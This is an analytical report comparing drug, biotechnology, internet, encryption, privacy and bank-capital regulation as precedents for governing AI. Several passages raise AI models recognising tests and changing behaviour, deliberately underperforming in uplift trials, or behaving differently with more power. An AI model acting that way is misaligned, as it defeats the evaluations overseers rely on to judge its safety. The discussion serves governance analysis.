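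Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. Companies now needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, whereas before they could sell it if the agency didn't object in time. They also had to show that the drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies by qualified experts. Kelsey had to find reasons to object to keep thalidomide off the market, but after 1962 an official with the same doubts could wait for better evidence.

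### How a trial can replace an explanation

Patients often get better without treatment, or feel better because they expect to. Doctors who believe in a drug may also see improvement that isn't there. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), the purpose of a clinical study is to separate a drug's effect from influences like these. Researchers usually do this by randomly assigning patients to the drug or a placebo and, where possible, keeping both patients and doctors from knowing who got which.

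Suppose a trial randomly assigns 500 patients to a drug and 500 to a dummy pill, and 70% recover on the drug compared with 60% on the dummy pill. If the drug did nothing, chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one trial in 1,000. Random assignment makes other explanations unlikely because it spreads age, diet, severity of illness and all other factors, including unknown ones, roughly evenly between the groups.

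A reviewer needs to know medicine and statistics to assess the evidence for a drug, but doesn't need to know what the drug does inside a cell. The FDA approved lithium for mania in 1970, and scientists still disagree about how it works. It matters less that a drug's maker understands the drug better than the agency does, because the agency is expert in how drugs are tested.

Trials also limit how many people face an unknown risk at once. eCFR's *Phases of an investigation* describes the three phases and their usual sizes. The last column of the table shows how common a side effect could still be, with 95% confidence, if a trial of the given size found no cases of it.

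| Phase | Main purpose | Usual number of people | Side effect that could go unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Learn how the body handles the drug and what happens as doses rise | 20 to 80 | Up to 1 in 27 (80 people) |
| 2 | Test whether it works against a particular disease, and find common short-term risks | No more than several hundred | Up to 1 in 100 (300 people) |
| 3 | Weigh overall benefits against risks | Several hundred to several thousand | Up to 1 in 1,000 (3,000 people) |

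Even a large trial will usually miss a rare danger. If a drug seriously harms one person in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one case. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will be seriously harmed. The FDA therefore requires companies to report problems after approval, and can add warnings or have a drug withdrawn.

The FDA is lowering the amount of trial evidence it normally expects. For decades it generally wanted two successful trials, though it made many exceptions. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a new draft would make one trial plus supporting evidence the default. A useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing a single trial at the usual statistical standard, and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. Under the draft, the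 agency would partly offset this higher risk by generally expecting either a "highly persuasive" trial or strong supporting evidence, though much will depend on how strictly reviewers apply those terms.

### Company data, fees and deadlines

Drug companies design, pay for and run most of the trials the FDA relies on. The agency can demand individual patients' records and repeat the company's analysis, so it doesn't have to rely on a summary. But it inspects few of the sites where the data are collected. In 2007 the US health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites over the previous several years.

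OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, shows what can happen when a regulator accepts a claim without this kind of testing. When the FDA approved the drug in 1995, it let the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, state on the label that the tablets' slow release was believed to reduce the risk of abuse, though no trial had shown this. People soon learned to crush the tablets to get the whole dose at once. The FDA removed the statement in 2001, after abuse had become widespread. The official who oversaw the review later went to work for Purdue. That fits Laffont and Tirole's account of capture through the prospect of a job, but it does not prove that the job was a reward.

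Companies also pay for much of the review. Under a 1992 law, the FDA charges them fees and in return commits to deadlines. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review article for emergency physicians, reports that the fee for one application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016. By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

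A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, and a senior official objected that the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted to omitting four or five severe warnings, said the FDA had missed others, and published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received the most serious kind of warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few errors in the records could change them noticeably.

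*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) gives firmer evidence from a longer study. For urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, the monthly rate of approval was about eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, and it fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Urgent drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such peak. The researchers also followed 337 drugs submitted between 1993 and 2006. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new severe warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. If 5% of other drugs received a new severe warning, about 15% of the deadline drugs would.

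Difficult drugs may take longer to review and also cause more problems afterwards. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, and a comparison with drugs from before the deadlines gave similar results. These checks make the alternative explanation less likely but cannot rule it out, because the deadlines were not assigned at random. Data on the FDA's advisory committees suggested that officials under time pressure cut short the last stage of review, when they decide on warnings and plans for managing risks.

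Delay also kills people, though these deaths are harder to see. If a new drug would save 5,000 lives a year, approving it 14 months sooner saves about 5,800. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, without much improving the ones that remained. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and was falling in other countries too. Carpenter and colleagues found that deadlines do some harm, but they accept that the benefit of faster access may outweigh it.

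The FDA has also tried to shorten the wait by approving some drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, on condition that companies finish the research later. This condition has proved hard to enforce. For the cancer drugs examined in *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, 40% of the follow-up obligations to the FDA were late or behind schedule, as were 61% of those to its European counterpart. Once a drug is on sale, companies have little to lose by delaying the research, and officials rarely withdraw an approval. A government that approved an AI model on condition of later safety research would probably have the same problem.

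### Reputation as a defence against capture

The FDA has often resisted capture, even though it depends on the industry for its data and half of its review budget. Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that it resists because its officials depend on their standing with doctors, scientists, patients, courts and Congress. Kelsey became a national hero for refusing to approve a company's drug. That kind of reputation lets an agency make firms run expensive trials without taking many of them to court, and its officials have a strong reason to protect that reputation.

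People who think industry has captured the FDA point to how the agency negotiates its fees. Before each renewal of the fee law, the FDA writes a letter committing itself to certain goals. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* finds that successive rounds have made the agency's relationship with industry more cooperative, and that companies praised the goals in a recent letter, which included earlier and more frequent contact with FDA staff. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug named in the article's title in 2021, although its outside advisers had voted overwhelmingly that the evidence fell short. Three of the advisers resigned in protest. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, sharply limited coverage, and the manufacturer later abandoned the drug. Many experts thought the FDA had judged wrongly, but other institutions were able to act on their own.

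The deadline studies fit neither account perfectly. Favouring manufacturers does not easily explain why the FDA would rush approvals, because manufacturers also lose money when a drug is withdrawn or given a severe warning. Carpenter and colleagues suggest more simply that a missed deadline is visible at once and can reduce the agency's funding for staff, while a bad approval may damage its reputation only years later, or not at all. An agency's concern for its reputation therefore protects the public best against mistakes that people will soon notice and blame on the agency. Many failures of AI oversight might be slow to appear and hard to trace.

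A regulator also needs staff to maintain its reputation. *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*, a medical review, reports that the FDA cut about 3,500 jobs in April 2025, more than one in six. The division that answers safety questions from doctors and the public lost at least three quarters of its staff.

### Dangerous pathogens and made-to-order DNA

Government control is much weaker over research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other microbe new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, often to learn how it might evolve or to prepare vaccines. It became controversial in 2011, when two teams altered a deadly bird flu so it could pass through the air between ferrets. The US government paused funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017 and issued oversight policies in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

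In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research and to write a stricter policy. Forty projects were suspended that year, according to the Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026). About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The new policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, followed on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for experiments with any of seven results, including easier transmission, resistance to treatment and the revival of an extinct pathogen, if they could do serious harm to society. It replaces earlier lists of particular pathogens with a judgment about risk. Scientists must decide whether their own proposals fall under the ban and certify the answer. Where the risk is only potential, a new independent body reviews the proposal,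 normally within 90 days.

That body may audit up to a quarter of the certificates in which scientists deny any such risk, and violators can lose federal research money for up to five years. A laboratory with $2 million a year in federal grants could therefore lose up to $10 million. With a 25% chance of an audit, the expected loss from a false certificate is at most $2.5 million, or half that if auditors recognise only half of the banned experiments. Penalties do less to stop scientists from honestly misjudging their own work.

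Specialists disagree about the policy, including some who wanted tighter control. Huxiu reports that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks the wording could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, expects the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warned that it would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. The policy is also unclear about when agencies must issue guidance. One passage gives them 120 days, which ended on November 17, and another gives them 180, which will end in January 2027. The 2025 suspensions remain until both the guidance and the review body are in place.

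The policy has the same gap as the 1976 guidelines. It governs people who take federal money, and a private laboratory that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. According to the policy itself, covering everyone would require a new law. People may also generally design a dangerous organism on a computer, as long as nobody proposes to make it.

Companies that make DNA to order are another point of control. They can compare each order with a database of dangerous genetic sequences and check who the customer is. Many screen orders this way voluntarily, and in 2024 the White House told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that do. Trump's 2025 order called for a revision of those rules within 90 days, but the July 2026 policy does not regulate DNA sellers. Screening also has to keep up with new design methods. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz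 and colleagues reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them, though a software update closed most of the gap.

The FDA's method offers little help in regulating research on altered viruses. A company can test a new drug cautiously on 20 volunteers, but a scientist can't find out whether an altered virus spreads between people without first making it, and can't run a trial on volunteers. So officials have to rely on expert opinion about an experiment that nobody has done.

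### Which advantages carry over to AI

An AI model may recognise a test and change its behaviour, which a drug cannot do. In drug trials, the patients and doctors may act differently if they know who is getting the drug, so researchers hide this from them by giving some patients a placebo. AI developers have no equivalent that reliably prevents a model from recognising a test and changing its behaviour.

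A controlled trial can still measure how much a model helps its users. Researchers can give half of a group of novices access to the model and the other half only the internet, then compare how well they perform harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a weapon. Researchers don't need to understand the model's internal workings to do this. The trial could underestimate the risk if the model deliberately underperformed, or if a determined group would get more out of it than the novices did.

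Staged exposure also partly carries over to AI. A developer can release a model to a few customers first, without access to sensitive systems, and a regulator could require this. The model is then in real use, so there is no artificial test for it to detect. But a model that behaves well with little power might not with more, and some harms take time to appear. A developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall every copy once the weights are public or stolen.

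Unlike drug companies, AI testers can run millions of trials cheaply and without endangering patients. If three million test conversations produce no case of some harm, its true rate is probably below one in a million, provided the conversations are a fair sample of real use. That condition is hard to meet because attackers, unlike patients taking a drug, deliberately search for the requests that make a model misbehave.

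The comparison between drug and AI regulation is weakest for harms that spread beyond the user. Most side effects fall on the person who takes the drug, so a trial of 3,000 patients provides 3,000 fairly independent chances to observe them. An AI model can help one user harm thousands of people who never agreed to the risk, and a single severe case could be a catastrophe. The FDA faced a milder version of this problem with opioids. Trials of OxyContin recorded pain and side effects in supervised patients, and could not have measured what happened once other people bought the tablets on the street.

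Drug approval also covers a fixed product with a stated use. Doctors may prescribe a drug for other purposes, but the molecule stays the same. AI developers often update their models, and customers use them for almost anything. In *New rules?*, Davies and Smakman (2024) compare British regulation of drugs, finance and carbon emissions, and warn that an AI system's good performance in one setting is weak evidence of how it will perform in another. They recommend monitoring AI systems after release and having regulators or independent bodies, not companies, develop the tests. They also caution against making a safety regulator responsible for promoting innovation, because a similar dual role caused difficulty for the US Atomic Energy Commission.

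*Certified Safe* (2024) recommends preparing for an approval system for frontier AI, based partly on the FDA's example. An AI regulator could immediately copy the 1962 rule that put the burden of proof on companies, but it would not yet have a test as trusted as the controlled trial. Statisticians and doctors had worked out the controlled trial before Congress required it, so the FDA could tell companies what good evidence looked like.

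Vermeer suggests that the governance of genetic engineering might be a good model for AI that is widely accessible but could pose great risks. The model would work less well for frontier developers, because much of its force in the United States has come from the government's power to withhold research money, and these companies raise their money elsewhere.

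## The record of internet and encryption regulation, and the three histories compared

The US government paid for much of the early internet, so it could have used that funding to shape the technology too. Instead it handed the main network to private companies in 1995, and over the next two years it chose to leave them largely unregulated. By 2000 it had also lost a long fight to control encryption, although its own experts had led that field for decades. Europe has since passed much stricter rules for internet companies. But by April 2026, companies had paid only about half a percent of the data protection fines imposed by Ireland, which oversees many of the largest internet companies.

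### A decision to leave the internet alone

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, was the publisher of a user's message because the company moderated its message boards. An earlier ruling had found CompuServe, a rival that did not moderate, not liable for what its users posted. Together the rulings gave companies a reason to stop moderating. Congress responded in February 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of its users' posts and protects sites that remove material in good faith.

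According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230*, a federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the law bars lawsuits over a site's decision to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content, and many other courts adopted this reading. The law has exceptions, including federal crimes and copyright, but it removed much of the threat of lawsuits. Lawsuits are a form of control that needs no expert agency, because the injured person brings the case.

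The Clinton White House set out the rest of the policy in *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, published on July 1, 1997. It argued that the private sector should lead, that governments should encourage self-regulation, and that new rules were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted". President Clinton told the heads of all federal departments and agencies to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997). *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), a law firm's newsletter, reports that 18 federal agencies worked on the framework, and that Ira Magaziner, the adviser in charge, described it as a government commitment not to act.

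The worry that rules would become outdated was about the state's capacity, since legislators work more slowly than engineers. The other reasons were mostly economic. The administration expected online trade to grow quickly and wanted to stop other governments from taxing or restricting it. It also promised to reconsider its policy on privacy if self-regulation failed. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, concluded that self-regulation had fallen short and asked Congress for a general online privacy law, but Congress did not pass one.

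Congress did act on children's privacy. A 1998 law requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13, and in 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle charges that they had broken it. The FTC, which enforces the law, was dealing with the same technology for adults and children, so the lack of similar protection for adults was mainly a political choice. But the FTC still might not have been able to police the whole internet, because a narrow law is easier to enforce.

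Politics also explains why Section 230 has been so hard to change. According to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, Democrats want platforms to remove more harmful material and Republicans want them to remove less. California legislators were still debating the law in June 2026. An analysis of *HR 117* (2026) for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection credits Section 230 with allowing search engines and social media to flourish, but also points to cases in which it protected platforms from liability for shocking harms.

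Vermeer thinks the early internet may be a best case for governance led by the private sector, although the government gave up some control over its own interests. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a private body that writes technical standards, once refused a US request to make lawful wiretapping easier. Vermeer also uses the internet to illustrate the Collingridge dilemma, in which the harm a new technology does becomes clear only after it has become hard to change.

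### How the government lost control of encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, had most of the country's expertise in it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that lets two people communicate secretly without having agreed on a key in advance. The NSA hoped for legal power over such research, but a committee of academics and officials proposed only that researchers voluntarily show it their papers before publication. Vermeer considers this an early success, because the two sides had agreed on what the NSA could reasonably ask. Diffie and Landau (2005), who both campaigned against the government's encryption policy, call its attempt "a dramatic failure" in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th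 Century and the 21st*.

The government had more success with export controls. It classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence for each foreign sale. Diffie and Landau explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want the expense of two versions of each product. The controls therefore also weakened encryption in the United States, although no law banned its use there.

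Under a 1992 deal, companies could easily export products with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 56-bit key would have taken the same computer about 5,500 years.

In April 1993 the government offered companies a stronger product that they could export, the Clipper chip for telephones. It had an 80-bit key and a cipher designed by the NSA. The government would keep a copy of every chip's key, split between two agencies, and combine the halves when police had legal authority to listen. Using the chip was voluntary, but officials planned to buy so many that it would become the standard. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of the 320 public comments on the plan were favourable, and that 80% of Americans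 in a 1994 poll opposed it.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, then found a flaw. Each chip had to send extra data that the government needed to find the key, and the receiving chip was supposed to reject a call without it. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that a user could pass this check with useless data and make a strongly encrypted call that the government could not read.

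A panel of outside experts had already reviewed the chip's cipher and found it strong, but the flaw was in the system around it. Blaze found the flaw by experimenting with a related device that the NSA had lent for testing, with permission to publish the results. Even an agency with the best specialists in the country could benefit from letting an outsider test its work.

Kehl and colleagues call this discovery the "final death blow" to the Clipper chip. Blaze thinks the plan would have failed anyway. Criminals had no reason to choose a system that the police could read, and a database of everyone's keys would have attracted spies. The chip also made encryption expensive just as software was making it almost free. AT&T's Clipper telephone device cost more than $1,000.

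Software made the export controls hard to enforce too. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government did not try to stop it. In 1996 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. Thirteen of the panel's sixteen members had security clearances, so the government could not easily dismiss them as uninformed.

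Companies also lobbied Congress, and by 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. The administration gave way that September. New rules in January 2000 let companies export most mass-market encryption with keys of any length. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) shows that the government still reviewed products before sale, required reports on exports and could review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments.

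Whether the policy failed depends on its purpose. Diffie and Landau judge that export controls kept encryption from spreading widely for forty of their fifty years. Vermeer agrees that they probably slowed its spread, but notes that determined users, probably the people who worried the NSA most, could still get it. The controls also led companies to build weak encryption into products and standards, and researchers were still finding the resulting security holes in 2023.

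Police were still able to use wiretaps, which some officials had feared they would lose. Blaze reports that in 2010 police encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and that it never prevented them from recovering evidence. Those figures leave out locked devices and any wiretaps that police did not attempt because they expected encryption.

The NSA's expertise was of little use against foreign competitors, free software that people could copy, and courts that might treat computer code as protected speech. For the same reason, Vermeer warns AI policymakers against relying on control of software or model weights.

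### Europe's data protection law and the Irish bottleneck

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. It limits how organisations can use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Meta, Google, TikTok and many others, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

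The commission grew from 213 staff in early 2024, according to Euronews (2025), to 295 by the end of 2025. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives its budget as €29.12 million. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, so it took in the equivalent of the commission's budget in less than two hours. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) reports that the commission asked for about €10 million more, partly to counter what it called an unfair narrative that it was soft on big technology companies.

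The commission's workload has also grown. It received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up from 11,091 in 2024, and concluded 11,734. Many people used AI to write their complaints, which made the paperwork longer and more complex. AI can therefore strain a regulator that has never had to evaluate a frontier model.

Large cases take years. A privacy group complained on the day the law took effect that Facebook and Instagram had no valid legal basis for using people's data to target advertisements. The commission fined Meta €390 million on December 31, 2022, more than four and a half years later. An inquiry into TikTok's transfers of data to China ran from September 2021 to April 2025 and ended in a €530 million fine.

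The companies have paid little of this money. The Data Protection Commission had imposed €4.04 billion in fines by April 2026 and collected about €20 million, of which €17 million came from a single fine on Meta. Every larger fine was under appeal. Irish law requires a court to confirm a fine before the company has to pay, and an appeal stops collection until the court decides. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that the commission had collected €125,000 of the more than €530 million it imposed in 2025.

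Delay weakens deterrence even if the companies eventually lose. If a company earns 8% a year on its money, paying €390 million after eight years costs it the same as paying about €210 million at once, unless a court adds interest.

Other European regulators have also found the Irish commission too lenient. It proposed no fine in a case about Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but the board of national regulators overruled it, and in 2023 the commission fined Meta a record €1.2 billion. Critics suspect that the industry has captured the commission, because Ireland depends heavily on technology companies for jobs and tax. In October 2025 the Irish government appointed a commissioner, Niamh Sweeney, who had earlier led public policy for Facebook in Ireland. Neither fact proves that the commission favours the industry, and it has imposed some of the largest privacy fines in the world.

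The commission has been faster when it acted before a product's launch. In 2024 it had Meta halt an AI tool in Europe over concerns about training language models on Facebook and Instagram users' data, Euronews reports. Meta resumed the training about a year later, after making changes. Meta had to wait while the commission examined its plans, whereas companies that appeal fines can keep their money while the courts deliberate.

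### Facebook's broken promises, and the newer European laws

The FTC has collected more money from Facebook than Ireland has from all companies combined. Under a settlement that became final in 2012, Facebook promised not to mislead users about privacy and to hire an outside auditor to check its privacy programme every two years. This delegated oversight missed a major failure. In its report for early 2015 to early 2017, the auditor found that the programme was working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users without their permission.

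The FTC opened an investigation in March 2018, after newspapers revealed the extent of the problem. Facebook settled for $5 billion in July 2019, so there was no appeal. At the time the agency had only about 40 full-time staff working on privacy and data security. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal, partly because they thought it would not change how the company made money. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then called Meta, had broken the new order as well.

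The EU tried to avoid another Irish bottleneck when it wrote the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission enforces the law against the largest platforms itself and charges them for supervision. It opened its first formal case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. It found that X had misled users about verified accounts, kept an inadequate public record of advertisements and obstructed researchers. Such transparency failures are easier to prove than harm to public debate. Later that month, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country and accused European officials of censorship.

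Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, had hired about 350 people to work on online safety before most duties under the country's new online safety law took effect in 2025. It can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Its first fine under the law, in October 2025, was £20,000 against 4chan, an American message board that had ignored its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an American court. Two months later Ofcom fined a pornography company £1 million for inadequate age checks. These early cases against small companies are weak evidence of how Ofcom would fare against a company with Meta's legal resources. But the 4chan case shows that even a well-staffed regulator has trouble enforcing its fines against a company with no assets in the regulator's country.

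### The three histories side by side

In most of these internet cases, officials understood the violation well enough to describe it in detail. They had more trouble reaching a decision, defending it in court and making the company comply. The table compares this record with those of nuclear power and biotechnology.

| | Nuclear technology | Biotechnology and drugs | Internet and encryption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
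| Who held the expertise | The US government at first; in Japan, the plant operator | Scientists and companies, though the FDA knew how to assess trials | Government and universities at first, then companies; the NSA for encryption |
| What officials could count or test | Nuclear material and reactor parts | A drug's effects in a controlled trial; much less for altered viruses | Some data practices and advertising records, but not copies of software |
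| Who bore the burden of proof | The company, before building or running a plant | The company, for new drugs; scientists largely certified their own experiments | Usually the regulator or the injured person, after release |
| How capture arose, or may have | A duty to promote the industry; reliance on the operator's knowledge | Fees, deadlines and possible future jobs | A policy of letting industry lead; Ireland's economic dependence |
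| What disaster or scandal came first | Three Mile Island, Iraq's secret programme and Fukushima each led to reform | A poisonous medicine in 1937 and thalidomide in 1961; none before the gene-splicing rules | Cambridge Analytica, before the $5 billion settlement; no single disaster before Europe's privacy law |
| How long a working regime took | 21 years from private licensing to a separate US regulator (1954–1975) | 24 years from the first drug safety reviews to proof that drugs work (1938–1962); about two for gene splicing | 22 years from Section 230 to Europe's privacy law (1996–2018), with the largest fines still unpaid in 2026 |

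Differences in expertise do not explain why some regulators succeeded and others failed. The US Atomic Energy Commission and the NSA both had outstanding specialists, yet the Commission lost the public's trust and the NSA lost control of encryption. The FDA has regulated many drugs without anyone knowing exactly how they work. But too little expertise can do damage, as it did in Japan before the Fukushima accident.

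The regulators that did best could check a company's claims against something the company did not fully control, such as the weight of plutonium in a store or the results of a randomised trial. They also tended to benefit from delay. A drug company earns nothing from a new drug until the FDA approves it, so when officials are unsure, it has a strong reason to supply better evidence. By contrast, a company appealing an Irish fine has a reason to prolong the case, because it can keep selling its product and does not have to pay during the appeal.

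Officials can still rush an approval, as they did with the large reactors of the 1960s and perhaps with some drugs near a deadline. A regulator can also lose this advantage once a product is in use, as happened with the Davis-Besse reactor and with drug companies' overdue follow-up research.

Most of the stronger rules in the table followed a disaster or scandal. The gene-splicing rules are the main exception, and the scientists who proposed them had little money at stake. AI regulators may not be able to wait for a disaster, because the first one could be much worse than Three Mile Island.

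### Why three famous cases are weak evidence

The three histories fit these explanations, but they would fit many others. Unlike most internet services, nuclear plants and drugs are physical products that need approval in advance and that people readily fear. With so few cases, nobody can tell which difference mattered most.

Chance alone can also produce a convincing pattern. Suppose someone labels each of the three histories a success or a failure and then considers six possible causes. If a coin toss decided whether each cause was present in each history, any one cause would have a one in eight chance of matching all three outcomes. The chance that at least one of the six would match is about 55%.

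People also disagree about which cases were successes. Vermeer counts nuclear technology and the internet as mostly successful and encryption as a cautionary tale. Someone concerned with privacy might call the internet a failure and the defeat of encryption controls a victory.

Another problem is that Vermeer chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people already cite them in debates about AI. Famous cases tend to involve dramatic failures or unusual achievements, so they are a poor guide to what agencies usually do.

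In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) tried to find precedents by searching US federal agencies systematically rather than relying on intuition. They scored each agency on how many restrictions it imposes, the share of its staff with doctorates, its fines against large companies, and how often its regulations mention assessing risk and uncertainty. They listed 16 agencies that scored in the top 5% overall.

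The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the FDA were both on the list, so the usual examples are reasonable. But the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked first, and under one way of combining the measures it scored about twice as high as the next agency. Six of the 16 were financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve. The list also included the offices that oversee railways and commercial space launches, which AI researchers had rarely studied, but it did not include the FTC.

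The search was better at finding neglected cases than at ranking them. The FDA judges statistical evidence every day, but it scored zero for assessing uncertainty because the measure counted particular words in regulations. Its highest-scoring regulation concerned food labels. The FDA also lost points because it usually stops the sale of dangerous products instead of fining companies. Anderson-Samways and colleagues had to drop a sixth measure, attention to rare catastrophes, because they could not get valid results. They present the list only as cases worth studying. High scores don't show that an agency succeeded, and studying only high-scoring agencies could not show whether their shared features make a difference.

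Comparing different rules within one agency can be more informative, because the agency's expertise and politics stay much the same. The EPA, for example, requires a company to register a pesticide and supply evidence of its safety before selling it. But under a 1976 law, most industrial chemicals could stay on sale unless the EPA proved that they posed an unreasonable risk. The agency spent ten years building a case against asbestos and banned most uses in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later. Congress strengthened the law in 2016, and the EPA banned the last type of asbestos still entering the country in 2024.

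This suggests that the burden of proof matters even when a regulator has plenty of experts. But pesticides differ from industrial chemicals in other ways, and the EPA can be slow with them too. In 2007, environmental groups asked it to ban chlorpyrifos, a pesticide already in wide use, from food crops. The agency did so in 2021, and a court overturned the ban in 2023.

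## Statistical studies, a field experiment and accident inquiries in other industries

Researchers can isolate a rule's effect more easily when the same firm faces two rules at once, or when chance decides which firms face which rule. Studies of banks, factories and patent examiners come close to these conditions. They find that firms, and the people who depend on them for money or jobs, often bias their judgments in the firm's favour, and that independent checks reduce this bias. Inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX and Volkswagen's diesel cars show in more detail how regulators missed what people inside a firm knew, although those cases are famous only because something went badly wrong.

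### Banks that estimate their own risk

Under Basel II, banks need more capital for loans that are more likely to default. Large banks may estimate that likelihood with their own models once a supervisor has approved them. Many have more than 100 such models, with thousands of parameters.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examined how this worked in Germany from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data applied to use their own models, but those 45 made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years each bank could have some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others whose models were still awaiting approval. The bank estimated the risk of default for both, but a low estimate reduced the capital requirement only where the model had been approved.

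| | Bank's estimate sets the capital requirement | Still waiting for approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average yearly risk of default, as the banks estimated it | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that actually defaulted, by year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans that looked safer in the banks' reports were more likely to default. The banks also charged more interest on them, which suggests they knew about the extra risk.

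Some companies borrowed from two of these banks at once. Both banks estimated the company's chance of defaulting within a year, but only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. The estimates that affected capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower than the others for the same company in the same year. Behn and colleagues roughly calculate that using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the capital requirement for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

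The bias was largest where it saved the most capital, for example at banks that had little to spare. But Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks did not lower their estimates for existing customers when the new rules began to apply to them. The bias was larger for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it.

A bank can understate its risk without inventing numbers, because modelling risk involves many choices, such as which years of data to use. Suppose five equally reasonable models give estimates that scatter randomly around the true value, with a standard deviation of 20%. If the bank submits the lowest estimate, that estimate will be about 23% too low on average, even though a supervisor could find nothing wrong with the model that produced it.

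Defaults are also too rare to expose the bias quickly. If a bank has 1,000 loans and estimates a default risk of 1.8%, it expects 18 defaults a year. If the true risk is 2.5%, it will have about 25. But a bank whose estimate was correct would have 25 or more defaults about one year in fifteen by chance alone, and more often if a recession hit many borrowers together. A bank that underestimated its risk can therefore plausibly blame bad luck. Behn and colleagues could see the pattern because they had data on tens of thousands of loans from many banks.

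The supervisors required at least three years of internal use before approving a model. The approved models were better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, but their overall estimates of risk were too low. A supervisor who looked mainly at how well a model ranked borrowers could have missed this.

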